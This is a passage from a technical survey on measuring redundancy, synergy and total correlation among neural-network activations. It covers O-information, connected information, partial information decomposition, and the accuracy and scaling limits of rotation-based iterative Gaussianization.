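A negative O-information also needs a baseline. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) draws binary and Gaussian systems at random and finds that large ones are mostly synergy-dominated, with an average O-information that falls without limit as the number of variables grows. A trained network's activations are not drawn at random in this way, but this result is still a reason not to treat a negative value as a sign of learning.

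### Removable neurons in a synergistic group

An engineer may call a neuron redundant if the rest of the network can replace it, whereas in information theory redundancy usually means information that several neurons each carry on their own. Each neuron in the parity group is redundant in the engineer's sense because it can be reconstructed from the other two together, although neither of them can replace it alone.

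T and B add up to the total of what each neuron shares with all the others:

$$T + B = \sum_{i=1}^n I(X_i; X_{-i})$$

This sum is 3 bits for both the three copies and the parity group, so testing how well the other neurons predict each one gives the same result for both groups. Removing more than one neuron shows the difference. Removing two of the copies loses no information, while removing two neurons from the parity group loses 1 bit.

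The neuron that sums a hundred independent neurons is a more extreme example. In the Gaussian version, where the hundred explain 99% of its variance, T is 2.30 nats. The sum neuron shares 2.30 nats with the rest of the group, and each of the hundred shares 0.34 nats, so T + B is 36.7 nats. B is therefore 34.4 nats and Ω is about −32 nats. An engineer could replace the sum neuron almost perfectly, but because this requires a combination of neurons, the group is strongly synergy-dominated by O-information. A search for joint redundancy only in groups with positive O-information would miss this group.

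### Sign conventions

For three variables, the O-information equals an older quantity called interaction information or co-information:

$$I(X_1;X_2) - I(X_1;X_2 \mid X_3)$$

The second term is the average mutual information between X₁ and X₂ once X₃ is known. Subtracting in this order gives +1 for identical bits and −1 for parity. Other researchers, including Timme and colleagues, subtract in the opposite order, so for them a negative interaction information means that redundancy exceeds synergy.

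The sign can even change within a paper. *Network information and connected correlations* (Schneidman, Still and colleagues, 2003) equates two expressions for the three-way quantity that have opposite signs. One combines entropies and gives +1 for three identical bits, while the other subtracts the pairwise mutual informations from T and gives −1. The paper's table of worked values follows the first. Readers can check the convention in any paper by calculating the value for three identical bits.

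Interaction information is also defined for larger groups, but its sign no longer shows whether redundancy or synergy dominates. In the convention that gives −1 for three parity bits, it is +1 for four, and the sign keeps alternating as bits are added. The O-information is −1 for three parity bits, −2 for four, −3 for five and so on.

### Connected information

A dependence can also be described by how many neurons must be observed together to find it. Schneidman and colleagues divide T into parts on this basis.

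Suppose we know only the distribution of each neuron's activity by itself. Many joint distributions fit this knowledge, and the one with the highest entropy treats the neurons as independent. If we then learn the joint distribution of every pair, fewer distributions fit, so the highest possible entropy falls or stays the same. We can continue with every group of three, then four, until only the true distribution is left. At each stage, the maximum-entropy distribution contains no dependence beyond what the known statistics require.

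Let $S_k$ be the highest entropy compatible with the distributions of all groups of k neurons. The connected information of order k is the drop in entropy at that stage:

$$C_k = S_{k-1} - S_k$$

It is never negative. When the terms from order 2 to order n are added, everything cancels except $S_1 - S_n$. $S_1$ is the sum of the separate entropies and $S_n$ is the true joint entropy, so

$$C_2 + C_3 + \dots + C_n = T.$$

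For three identical bits, the pairwise distributions require the first neuron to equal the second and the second to equal the third. Only one joint distribution fits these pairs, so the maximum entropy drops from 3 bits to 1, and all 2 bits of T are of order 2. In the parity group, every pair looks like two independent fair bits, so the maximum-entropy distribution gives all eight states equal probability and has an entropy of 3 bits. The maximum falls to the true entropy of 2 bits only when we include the joint distribution of all three neurons, so all of T is of order 3.

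The AND function is less obvious. The pairwise distributions show that the output neuron is never on when either input is off, so it can be on only when both inputs are on. The output is on a quarter of the time, and the two inputs are on together a quarter of the time, so the output must be on whenever both inputs are. The pairwise distributions therefore determine the whole distribution, and T is entirely of order 2.

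| Value in bits | Identical bits | AND | Fixed parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total correlation T | 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Dual total correlation B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| O-information Ω | +1 | −0.19 | −1 |
| Sum of pairwise mutual informations | 3 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Connected information of order 2 | 2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Connected information of order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AND column shows that synergy does not require an interaction of order 3, though the two are related. In simulations of five on/off variables with random, fairly weak interactions, Rosas and colleagues found that Ω was usually close to zero when the interactions involved only pairs and became negative when the simulations also included higher-order interactions.

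Noise and the choice of which neurons to record can also change the order of a dependence. Schneidman and colleagues found that some kinds of noise give the AND function a part of order 3 and the parity function a part of order 2. In one of their examples, a hidden variable, which could represent an unrecorded neuron, switches three observed variables between an AND relation and a tendency to agree. Each relation involves only pairs, but their mixture can have a part of order 3. Recording only some of a layer's neurons may therefore suggest an order of interaction that would not appear in the whole layer.

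### Pair scores and pairwise models

"Pairwise" can refer to two methods. A pair score is a number calculated from two neurons at a time, such as their Pearson correlation, or an average or maximum of such numbers. A pairwise model is a joint distribution that matches the statistics of all the pairs at once and adds no further structure. For the AND function, the mutual information scores add up to 0.62 bits, while the pairwise model accounts for all 0.81 bits of T. For identical bits, the scores add up to 3 bits, while the model gives the correct 2. For parity, both methods give zero, and only a model with a three-way term can reproduce the dependence.

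For on/off neurons, the pairwise model has the form

$$P(x) = \frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big),$$

where each x is 0 or 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know it as the Ising model of magnetism. The h values control how often each neuron is on, and the J values control the direct coupling between pairs. Ten neurons need 10 h values and 45 J values, compared with 1,023 free numbers for an unrestricted joint distribution.

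The J values generally have no simple formula. The correlation between two neurons depends on their direct coupling and on every indirect path through other neurons, so a program has to adjust all the parameters together until the model's statistics match the data. Jansma notes that the computation needed for an exact evaluation of the fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

For continuous activations, the choice of which pairwise statistics the model matches also matters. Schneidman and colleagues use the full joint distribution of each pair. For on/off neurons, the averages and correlations determine that distribution, but for continuous neurons they usually don't. If X is distributed symmetrically around zero, X and X² have zero correlation, so a model fitted only to correlations would show no dependence between them. Their full joint distribution contains the whole dependence,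 which is of order 2 because there are only two variables.

### Synergy in Gaussian groups

If activations are jointly Gaussian, their averages, variances and correlations determine the entire distribution. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance matrix, so the pairwise model is exact. Every connected information above order 2 is therefore zero, but pair scores can still be misleading.

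In the summing example, each of the hundred neurons explains only 0.99% of the sum neuron's variance, but together they explain 99%. A researcher who misses this dependence by thresholding pairwise correlations needs a calculation that uses the whole correlation matrix, such as a linear regression or the determinant formula for T, not a measure of higher-order interactions.

The same structure appears with only three neurons. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the noise is an independent Gaussian with variance 0.5. The variance of X₃ is 2.5, so its squared correlation with each input is 1/2.5 = 0.4. Each input therefore shares −½ ln(1 − 0.4) = 0.26 nats with X₃. Together, the inputs explain 80% of the variance of X₃ and share −½ ln(1 − 0.8) = 0.80 nats with it. Because the inputs are independent, T is also 0.80 nats, while the pairwise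 mutual informations add up to 0.51 nats. Ω is about −0.29 nats, so the group is synergy-dominated without any interaction above order 2.

The synergy arises because each input acts as noise in an estimate of the other from the sum. In a noise-free example from *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (2015), one variable is A + B and another is B. B alone does not help predict A, but subtracting B from the sum gives A exactly.

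Caprioglio and colleagues give a precise condition for three Gaussian variables. If their correlations are a, b and c, Ω is negative when

$$2abc < (ab)^2 + (ac)^2 + (bc)^2 - (abc)^2.$$

If one correlation is zero and the other two are not, as in the example of the noisy sum, the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so synergy always dominates. It also dominates if the product of the three correlations is negative. For larger groups with weak correlations, Caprioglio and colleagues derive an approximation that can be written as

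$$\Omega \approx \sum_{i<j<k} r_{ij}\,r_{jk}\,r_{ik} \ \text{ nats},$$

with one term for every group of three. A researcher can therefore sometimes tell from the signs in a correlation matrix whether redundancy or synergy dominates. In exchange-rate data and brain scans, every group for which the corresponding sum was negative was synergy-dominated, even though many correlations were too strong for the approximation to be guaranteed. These analyses relied mainly on Gaussian estimates of Ω, so some agreement with a Gaussian formula is expected.

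Synergy is also common in Gaussian systems. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, shows that two Gaussian sources together often provide more information about a third variable than the sum of what they provide separately.

### Information about a target

The O-information gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID), an attempt to measure both amounts. Unlike T, PID splits the information that a group of sources provides about a chosen target. In a neural network, the sources might be two neurons and the target the correct label for an image.

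For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, there are four parts: redundant information (Red), which either source provides, unique information from each source (Un₁ and Un₂), and synergistic information (Syn), which requires both. They must satisfy three equations:

$$I(Y;X_1) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1$$

$$I(Y;X_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2$$

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

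Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives Red − Syn, which is the O-information of the three variables. To find each amount separately, researchers need another definition, usually of redundancy.

They do not agree on this definition. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, compare several proposals on the AND function, taking its output as the target. Each input provides 0.31 bits about the output, and the two together provide 0.81 bits. The following decompositions all satisfy the equations:

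| Definition of redundancy | Redundant (bits) | Unique to each input (bits) | Synergistic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that avoids negative parts | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Dependency-constraint measure | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Minimum mutual information (MMI) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

MMI sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. Williams and Beer's own measure takes the smaller of the two sources' amounts of information about each value of the target, then averages over those values. It gives the same result as MMI here. The independence of the inputs seems to favour zero redundancy, but the fact that they provide the same kind of evidence about the output, since either can rule out that it is on, seems to favour a positive value.

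A common objection to both MMI and the original measure uses two independent fair bits as the sources and the pair as the target. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, so both measures give 1 bit of redundancy, although the sources share no information. The identity property rules this out by requiring that, when the target is the pair of sources, the redundancy equals the mutual information between them, which is zero here.

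Rauh and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, prove that with three or more sources, no decomposition can satisfy both the identity property and Williams and Beer's axioms without sometimes producing negative parts. Suppose the sources are three parity bits, one per neuron, and the target is all three together. Each bit can also be recovered from the other two, and under the axioms this is 1 bit of redundancy for each neuron, or 3 bits in all. But the group contains only 2 bits in total, so another part must be −1 bit or lower.

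*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) identifies other sets of desirable properties that no measure can have together. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-source systems whose parts are identical under any decomposition of the standard type but whose total information differs, so adding up the parts cannot always give the total.

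*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that AI researchers should use PID despite these problems. Researchers describe many systems as "more than the sum of their parts" without a shared criterion, so their claims are difficult to compare or refute. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a relevant outcome. They accept the O-information as a practical summary but argue that precise claims need separate concepts of redundancy and synergy. They acknowledge that the theory does not determine which parts, target or redundancy measure to choose, and that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables.

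Their argument for a common vocabulary is stronger than the case for any particular number. Their examples mostly use MMI, which Van Santen and colleagues show gives the largest redundancy and synergy of any decomposition without negative parts. Suppose two neurons each encode the same fair bit, with independent errors 10% of the time. Each provides 0.53 bits about it, and together they provide 0.74 bits. MMI gives 0.53 bits of redundancy and 0.21 bits of synergy, while the decomposition with the least redundancy gives 0.32 bits of redundancy and no synergy. These neurons would therefore meet Riedl and Rosas's condition for emergence under MMI but not under the other decomposition.

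Under any definition of synergy and redundancy that avoids negative parts, a negative O-information of two sources and a target means there is at least that much synergy, and a positive one means there is at least that much redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues also separate the synergy that a pairwise model reproduces from the part that requires a three-way interaction. For the AND function, the pairwise model reproduces the entire O-information of −0.19 bits. For parity, it gives an O-information of zero, and the full −1 bit comes from the connected information of order 3.

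## Estimating total correlation by Gaussianization

Total correlation has a convenient formula for Gaussian activations and for small groups of on/off neurons. In other cases, researchers have to estimate it from a table of activations. The direct method is to first estimate the joint density by counting how many rows fall near each point, but in a large group of neurons, hardly any rows fall near any point. Suppose ten neurons are independent and take values evenly between 0 and 1. A cube that contains 1% of the rows must cover 63% of each neuron's range, because 0.63 to the tenth power is about 0.01. With 100 neurons, it must cover 95.5% of each range. The density estimate then averages over nearly the full range of every neuron, which hides finer structure in the joint distribution.

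Gaussianization avoids this step. It looks for an invertible map G that turns the activations into independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The output of G has a T of zero, so we can find the T of the original activations by keeping track of what G changed. If J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of G at x, then |det J(x)| is the factor by which G stretches a small volume around x. A smooth invertible map adds the average logarithm of this factor to the joint entropy. The joint entropy of n independent standard Gaussians is $\tfrac n2\ln(2\pi e)$, so the joint entropy of the activations is that value minus the average logarithm, and

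$$T(X) = \sum_{i=1}^n h(X_i) - \tfrac n2\ln(2\pi e) + E\big[\ln|\det J(X)|\big].$$

The first term needs only one-dimensional entropies, which are easy to estimate. The last term is harder to estimate because it requires the determinant of an n-by-n matrix at every data point. In their 2020 preprint, Laparra and colleagues describe this calculation as slow and prone to error.

Rotation-based iterative Gaussianization (RBIG) makes the calculation unnecessary. Chen and Gopinath proposed an iterative form of Gaussianization in 2000 that searched at each step for the most informative directions in the data. In *Iterative Gaussianization*, Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo (2011) showed that even random directions eventually lead to a Gaussian, so the search is not essential.

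### One round of RBIG

RBIG works in rounds, called layers, and each round has two parts. The first part Gaussianizes every neuron separately. A simple way to do this is to rank the neuron's N values, convert each rank r to the fraction (r − ½)/N, and replace the activation with the point below which that fraction of a standard Gaussian lies. With five inputs, the fractions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the new values are −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28, whatever the original activations were. Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo used cumulative histograms instead. Every column of the table now has a Gaussian distribution, but T is unchanged because an invertible change to a single neuron never affects it.

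The second part rotates the data, which replaces the n columns with n mixtures of them. For two neurons and an angle of 45 degrees, the mixtures are (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If the Gaussianized neurons are independent, every mixture is also a standard Gaussian. If they are dependent, some mixtures usually have a different variance or shape, which the next round can correct column by column. The rounds continue until the columns are still Gaussian after a rotation.

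After the first rotation, the columns no longer correspond to neurons. This does not affect the result, because RBIG adds up the drops in T, starting from its value for the original neural data.

### The drop in each round

Let x be the data at the start of a round, z the same data after the one-dimensional step, and y = Rz the data after the rotation R. We know that T(z) = T(x) and that every $z_i$ has the entropy of a standard Gaussian, $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e)$, or about 1.42 nats. A rotation does not stretch volumes, so h(y) = h(z). The drop in T is therefore

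$$T(x)-T(y) = \Big[\tfrac n2\ln(2\pi e) - h(z)\Big] - \Big[\sum_{i=1}^n h(y_i) - h(y)\Big] = \tfrac n2\ln(2\pi e) - \sum_{i=1}^n h(y_i).$$

The two joint entropies cancel, leaving only one-dimensional entropies.

The drop is never negative. Rotation preserves the sum of the variances, which is n after the one-dimensional step. For a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, and for a given sum of variances, the total entropy of n Gaussians is highest when all the variances are equal. The entropies of the $y_i$ therefore add up to at most $\tfrac n2\ln(2\pi e)$, and they reach it only if every $y_i$ is a standard Gaussian. Laparra and colleagues proved in 2011 that the drop equals the sum of the KL divergences between the $y_i$ and a standard Gaussian, which leads to the same conclusion.

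Adding up L rounds gives

$$T(x) = \frac{Ln}{2}\ln(2\pi e) - \sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(y_i^{(k)}\big) + T\big(y^{(L)}\big),$$

where $y^{(k)}$ is the data at the end of round k. The last term is the dependence that remains, and it is zero if the data have become fully Gaussian. If someone stops earlier and leaves it out, the result is too low. With exact one-dimensional entropies, RBIG can therefore underestimate T but never overestimate it.

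The 2020 preprint by Laparra and colleagues gives this total with N − 1 in place of N, although the sum covers N rounds. The formula as printed would lower the estimate by $\tfrac n2\ln(2\pi e)$, or 142 nats for 100 neurons. Their software presumably uses the correct total, because the errors in their tests are very small.

### Two neurons with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose two neurons are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their T is −½ ln(1 − 0.64) = 0.511 nats. The one-dimensional step changes nothing, because both neurons are already standard Gaussians. A rotation by an angle θ gives two mixtures with variances 1 + 0.8 sin 2θ and 1 − 0.8 sin 2θ, so the drop in T is

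$$-\tfrac12\ln\big(1-0.64\sin^2 2\theta\big).$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the data so that all correlations become zero, which here takes a rotation of 45 degrees. The variances become 1.8 and 0.2, so one round lowers the total correlation by −½ ln 0.36 = 0.511 nats and removes all the dependence.

At 22.5 degrees, the variances are 1.57 and 0.43, and the drop is only −½ ln 0.68 = 0.193 nats. When the next round scales both columns back to variance 1, their correlation is 0.686. Repeating the same rotation gives:

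| Round | Correlation at the start | Drop in T (nats) | T remaining (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.193 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.555 | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.316 | 0.026 | 0.027 |

Both rotations lead to the same T, but the second takes many more rounds. A random angle would remove 0.223 nats on average in the first round. An angle of 0 or 90 degrees would remove nothing, because the rotation either leaves the neurons unchanged or only swaps them and changes a sign.

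A single PCA round is also enough for some activations that are not Gaussian. If the one-dimensional step makes the neurons jointly Gaussian, the only remaining dependence is correlation, which PCA removes. Such data are said to have a Gaussian copula. *Non-iterative Gaussianization* (Rui and Tian, 2022) considers it too restrictive to assume a Gaussian copula for most practical data.

### Choosing the rotation

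Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo compared random rotations and PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for the rotation that makes the individual columns as non-Gaussian as possible. In theory, ICA removes the most dependence per round. They tested all three on 10,000 samples from a rotated cube of independent uniform variables and measured how long each method took to make the data Gaussian.

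| Rotation | Rounds, 2 variables | Rounds, 16 variables | Time, 16 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 139 | 0.7 seconds |
| PCA | 7 | 73 | 0.4 seconds |
| ICA | 3 | 22 | 4,603 seconds |

ICA needed the fewest rounds but was thousands of times slower, because finding each rotation requires its own iterative search. The remaining experiments used PCA.

PCA can miss joint dependence because it uses only correlations. Consider three standard Gaussian neurons whose absolute values are independent but whose signs are constrained so that the number of negative activations is always even. This is a continuous version of the earlier parity group. Any two of the neurons are independent, but T for all three is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Every column is already Gaussian and every correlation is zero, so the correlations provide no basis for a rotation. If PCA leaves the data unrotated, RBIG stops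 with an estimate of zero, as a pairwise comparison would.

Laparra and colleagues described this kind of stalling in 2011 but never saw it in real datasets. In a finite sample, the measured correlations are never exactly zero, so PCA still picks a rotation, but sampling noise determines which one. They suggest adding a few random rotations at the end as a check. Cramér and Wold proved that if every one-dimensional projection of the data is a standard Gaussian, the joint distribution is too, so random rotations cannot stall permanently. In the parity example, the sum of the three neurons divided by √3 has a skewness of about 0.59, while a Gaussian has a skewness of 0, so a rotation that includes this direction reveals the dependence.

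### Tests against known values

The most systematic test of RBIG is in the 2020 preprint. Laparra and colleagues generated data from distributions whose T they could calculate, with 3, 10, 50 or 100 variables, and repeated each test five times. The first set of data was Gaussian with random covariances. The second consisted of independent uniform variables multiplied by a random matrix, which they call "rotated" although the matrix also stretches the data. The third came from multivariate Student distributions, which resemble Gaussians but produce extreme values more often, especially when the parameter ν is small. In a Student distribution, an extreme value in one variable makes extreme values in the others more likely, so the variables are dependent even if they are uncorrelated.

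They compared RBIG with several other estimators, including one based on distances between neighbouring data points and the formula for Gaussian data. These are the average errors with 10,000 samples and 100 variables, as a percentage of the true T:

| Data | RBIG | Nearest neighbours | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.55 | 52.78 | 0.41 |
| Rotated uniform | 7.50 | 57.80 | 15.50 |
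| Student, ν = 3 | 12.71 | 17.41 | 21.12 |
| Student, ν = 5 | 7.10 | 22.53 | 15.39 |
| Student, ν = 20 | 1.31 | 35.56 | 3.43 |

RBIG was the most accurate of the three except on Gaussian data, where the Gaussian formula has the advantage of assuming the correct distribution. In low dimensions, RBIG was little or no more accurate than the nearest-neighbour estimator. With three Gaussian variables, for example, the errors were 0.87% and 0.94%.

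RBIG also had some large errors. With ten variables and ν = 3, its error was 32.9%, about twice that of the nearest-neighbour estimator. With three variables and ν = 20, it was 88.3%. The second error matters less, because the entropy formula for Student distributions gives a true T of only about 0.01 nats in that case, and RBIG was wrong by less than 0.01 nats. In the first case, T is about 1 nat, and RBIG missed it by about 0.3 nats. The percentage error can be large when there is almost no dependence to measure, so the absolute error is more useful for weakly dependent neurons.

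The smaller tests from 2011 support the same conclusion. With ten variables, Laparra and colleagues estimated 3.45 bits for Gaussian data with a true T of 3.40, and 5.8 bits for rotated uniform data with a true T of 6.24. With two uniform variables, they estimated 0.36 bits when the true value was 0.45, and an ordinary histogram gave a slightly closer estimate of 0.39.

RBIG can also estimate the mutual information between two groups of neurons, such as two layers. A researcher first Gaussianizes each group separately, which removes all the dependence within it, and then estimates the T of the two transformed groups together, which measures only the dependence between them. Subtracting separately estimated entropies would give the same quantity in theory, but if the groups are nearly independent, small errors in large entropies can exceed the mutual information itself. In the 2020 tests on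 Gaussian data with 100 variables, the error for mutual information was 11.7%, compared with 1.55% for T.

In one test on real images, Laparra and colleagues passed 1.2 million samples of three neighbouring pixels through a model of human vision and used RBIG to estimate how much the model reduced T. They also calculated the reduction from the derivatives of the model's known equations. The estimates closely followed the calculated values and deviated noticeably only for the few bright, high-contrast images, although images of just three pixels are an easy case.

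### How errors accumulate

RBIG replaces one difficult estimate with many easy one-dimensional estimates, and their errors add up. Laparra, Johnson and colleagues (2025) state in *Estimating Information Theoretic Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization*, the journal version of the preprint, that the total error depends linearly on the number of these estimates. With 100 neurons and 100 rounds, there are 10,000 of them.

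Random errors in the entropy estimates partly cancel, but a consistent bias accumulates. An entropy calculated from a histogram with k bins and N samples is too low by about (k − 1)/2N nats on average, which is 0.005 nats with 100 bins and 10,000 samples. Each underestimate makes the drop in T look larger, so 100 independent neurons would appear to lose 0.5 nats of dependence in each round. After 100 rounds, the estimate would be about 50 nats when the true value is zero. An implementation therefore has to correct for the bias or ignore drops below some threshold. A useful check is to run the same program on a table with each column shuffled separately, because any T above zero is then bias.

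The threshold also determines when to stop. Rui and Tian point out that iterative Gaussianization has no theoretically optimal stopping rule. Stopping too late adds bias and overfits the sample, while stopping too early misses real dependence. In 2011, Laparra and colleagues found that the transformation worked well on new data only if they stopped early. They suggested watching the cumulative reduction or testing statistically whether the data are Gaussian.

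### More neurons, more rounds

The tests in the 2020 preprint use at most 100 variables, while one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. *On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations* (Draxler, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) studies how the number of rounds grows with the number of variables.

They first asked how many rounds are needed to turn Gaussian data with an arbitrary n × n covariance matrix into exactly independent Gaussians. The matrix contains n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers. When the rotations are random, each round can adjust only n numbers, one scale for each column, so at least (n + 1)/2 rounds are needed.

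In practice, the remaining dependence only needs to be small. In the earlier approximation for weakly dependent Gaussian data, T is proportional to the sum of the squared correlations. A rotation moves some of this sum from the correlations to the variances, where the one-dimensional step can remove it. Draxler and colleagues show that, for n neurons, a random rotation moves a fraction of about 2/(n + 2) on average. (Their theorem prints an inequality in the wrong direction, but the proof and conclusions are consistent with this result.) Each round therefore removes, on average, about half of the remaining T for 2 neurons, 17% for 10 and 2% for 100.

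For 14,336 neurons, each round removes about 0.014% of the remaining T. Reducing T by 99% would take roughly 33,000 rounds and more than 470 million one-dimensional entropy estimates. Even a tiny bias in each estimate would add up to an error larger than the result.

Non-Gaussian data can be easier or harder to Gaussianize. Draxler and colleagues added variables to artificial datasets in different ways. The number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of variables when each new variable depended on all the earlier ones, and also when the new variables were independent noise, even though such noise doesn't change T. But when the new variables all depended on the same small core, the number of rounds stayed roughly constant.

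They found a mixture of these patterns in images of handwritten digits, which they scaled to sizes between 2 × 2 and 28 × 28 pixels. The number of rounds rose roughly in proportion to the number of pixels up to 10 × 10 and then levelled off. They extrapolated the number of rounds from the first 64, so the exact numbers are uncertain. They attribute the levelling off to larger images only adding detail that the other pixels largely determine. By the same reasoning, RBIG should work better on a network layer in which thousands of neurons carry a few shared signals than on one in which most neurons are unrelated, but none of these studies tested that on a network.

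Searching for better rotations can make the result worse when there are many neurons, because a finite sample contains patterns that the underlying distribution doesn't have. Draxler and colleagues drew 60,000 samples of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian variables, then searched for and found a projection in which the data appeared to have two separate peaks. A program that looks for the most non-Gaussian directions would treat this chance pattern as dependence and make Gaussian data less Gaussian, whereas PCA can deal with Gaussian data in one round.

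PCA has a milder form of the same problem. In a sample of this size, independent variables have squared correlations of about 1/60,000 on average. Over all 4.7 million pairs, these correlations add about 40 nats to the estimate of T, although the true value is zero. Draxler and colleagues expect learned rotations to work well in the first rounds, when the data are still far from Gaussian. Random rotations are safer in later rounds, but they make the least progress then.

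### Dependence that projections hide

RBIG uses only one-dimensional projections of the data. A projection that adds up many weakly related variables tends to look Gaussian, for the same reason that the sum of many dice rolls follows a bell curve. Draxler and colleagues found that random projections of their artificial data with 128 variables were very close to Gaussian in the two cases where the number of rounds grew steadily.

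Slow convergence can make the estimate too low. Suppose 100 neurons have 1 nat of dependence left. If this dependence is Gaussian, a random rotation exposes only about 0.02 nats of it, far less than the bias of 0.5 nats in the histogram example. A program that stops when it can't distinguish the measured drop from bias would stop and leave the remaining 1 nat out of its estimate.

High-order dependence is even harder to find. In the parity example with three neurons, the projection onto their sum was visibly skewed. If ten standard Gaussian neurons follow the same rule, so that an even number of them are always negative, T is again 0.69 nats and any nine of the neurons are independent. Every one-dimensional projection has the same first nine moments (the averages of its powers) as a Gaussian. The tenth moment differs by at most 0.4%, which is too little to detect in any realistic sample.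 RBIG would therefore treat the ten neurons as independent.

RBIG is therefore more sensitive to some forms of dependence than to others. It can detect much that pairwise correlations miss, including the dependence in Student distributions, but a low estimate for a large group does not prove that its neurons are independent. This matters for a given network only if its neurons have dependencies of such high order.

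### Neurons with exact zeros

The one-dimensional step needs each neuron's values to vary continuously. Laparra and colleagues specify that the cumulative distribution, the share of values at or below each point, must increase strictly, without gaps or jumps. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for 60% of inputs violates this condition because its cumulative distribution jumps from 0 to 60% at zero. No invertible function can spread that single value over 60% of a bell curve. If a program maps all the zeros to the same number, the transformed values are not Gaussian and the formula for the drop in T no longer holds.

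Breaking the ties at random solves this problem. We replace each zero with a random negative number, drawn independently for every neuron and input. T stays exactly the same because the draws are independent and setting the negative numbers back to zero recovers the original activations.

The draws have to be independent. Many sorting programs leave tied values in their original order, so if two neurons are silent on the same thousand inputs, both neurons' lowest ranks follow the row order. Their new values then rise together over those inputs, and RBIG measures a strong dependence that the sorting created. Even when ties are broken at random, the joint distribution has sharp edges between silent and active neurons, and RBIG may need many rounds to smooth them out.

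Breaking ties doesn't help when T is infinite, as it can be in a deterministic layer. The estimate then depends on the sample and the stopping rule unless the researcher adds noise first.

### Convolutions in place of rotations

In *Orthonormal Convolutions for the Rotation Based Iterative Gaussianization* (2022), Laparra, Hepburn and colleagues put the practical limit of ordinary RBIG at around a thousand dimensions. To handle whole images, they replaced the rotation with a convolution, which applies the same small filters at every position and has far fewer parameters than a general rotation.

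The formula for the drop in T holds only if the convolution acts like a rotation, which means that its matrix C must satisfy CᵀC = I, where I is the identity matrix. The filters were therefore trained so that applying the convolution and then its transpose reproduced the original image as closely as possible. In experiments with small colour photographs, also rewarding filters that gave mostly small outputs had the largest effect on how much T each round removed. This reward makes the individual columns less Gaussian, which leaves more for the next one-dimensional step to remove.

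The match is only approximate, and small deviations matter in high dimensions. If a convolution on 3,072 numbers shrinks every direction by just 0.1%, ignoring the shrinkage overstates the drop in T by about 3 nats in every round. The true T of these photographs is unknown, so we can use the reported reductions to compare how much dependence each version of the method removes, but not to judge how accurate the estimates are. The shortcut also doesn't carry over easily to the MLP neurons of a language model, because their order is arbitrary, whereas neighbouring pixels are related in similar ways across an image.

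### Uses in artificial networks and models of vision

In the 2020 preprint, Laparra and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict air temperature at three heights from satellite measurements reduced to 50 numbers. Its layers had 20, 10 and 3 neurons. They used RBIG to estimate the mutual information between each layer and the true temperatures during training. For the last layer, the mutual information rose quickly and then slowly. For the first layer, it rose more gradually and then levelled off. The information in the final predictions increased as the prediction error fell, which suggests that the estimates were sensible. The layer sizes are within the range tested on known distributions.

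Rodríguez, Giménez and Malo (2026), in *Information in a recurrent Retina-V1 network with realistic noise, feedback and nonlinearities*, applied RBIG to a larger system. Their model follows a visual signal from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1), which also sends signals back. They added noise to every stage and set its strength to match how well people detect and compare contrasts. Because the model includes both feedback and non-linear responses, no simple formula gives the amount of information about the image that reaches each stage, so they estimated it from 500,000 image patches of 16 × 16 pixels. To measure the mutual information between a patch and a stage of the same size, RBIG must Gaussianize 512 variables together.

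Rodríguez and colleagues ran the analysis with both random and PCA rotations. The results were consistent with the data processing inequality, the theorem that later stages of a processing chain cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. This is a fairly weak test, since an estimator that missed half the information at every stage would also pass. Their evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from earlier comparisons with exact results in simpler models of vision.

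Their abstract also states that feedback reduces the loss of information along the pathway. But they estimate information for only one strength of feedback and leave the comparison between strengths to future work. Instead, they compare how well the original image can be reconstructed from the noisy signal in V1 at different feedback strengths. Moderate feedback improved the reconstruction, while strong feedback made the network unstable and the error grew rapidly.

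## Other estimators and how much data they need

RBIG transforms the data in many small steps, and its errors build up with every step. Other estimators of total correlation assume a shape for the joint distribution, compare rows of the table with one another, or train a neural network.

### The Gaussian formula on ranks

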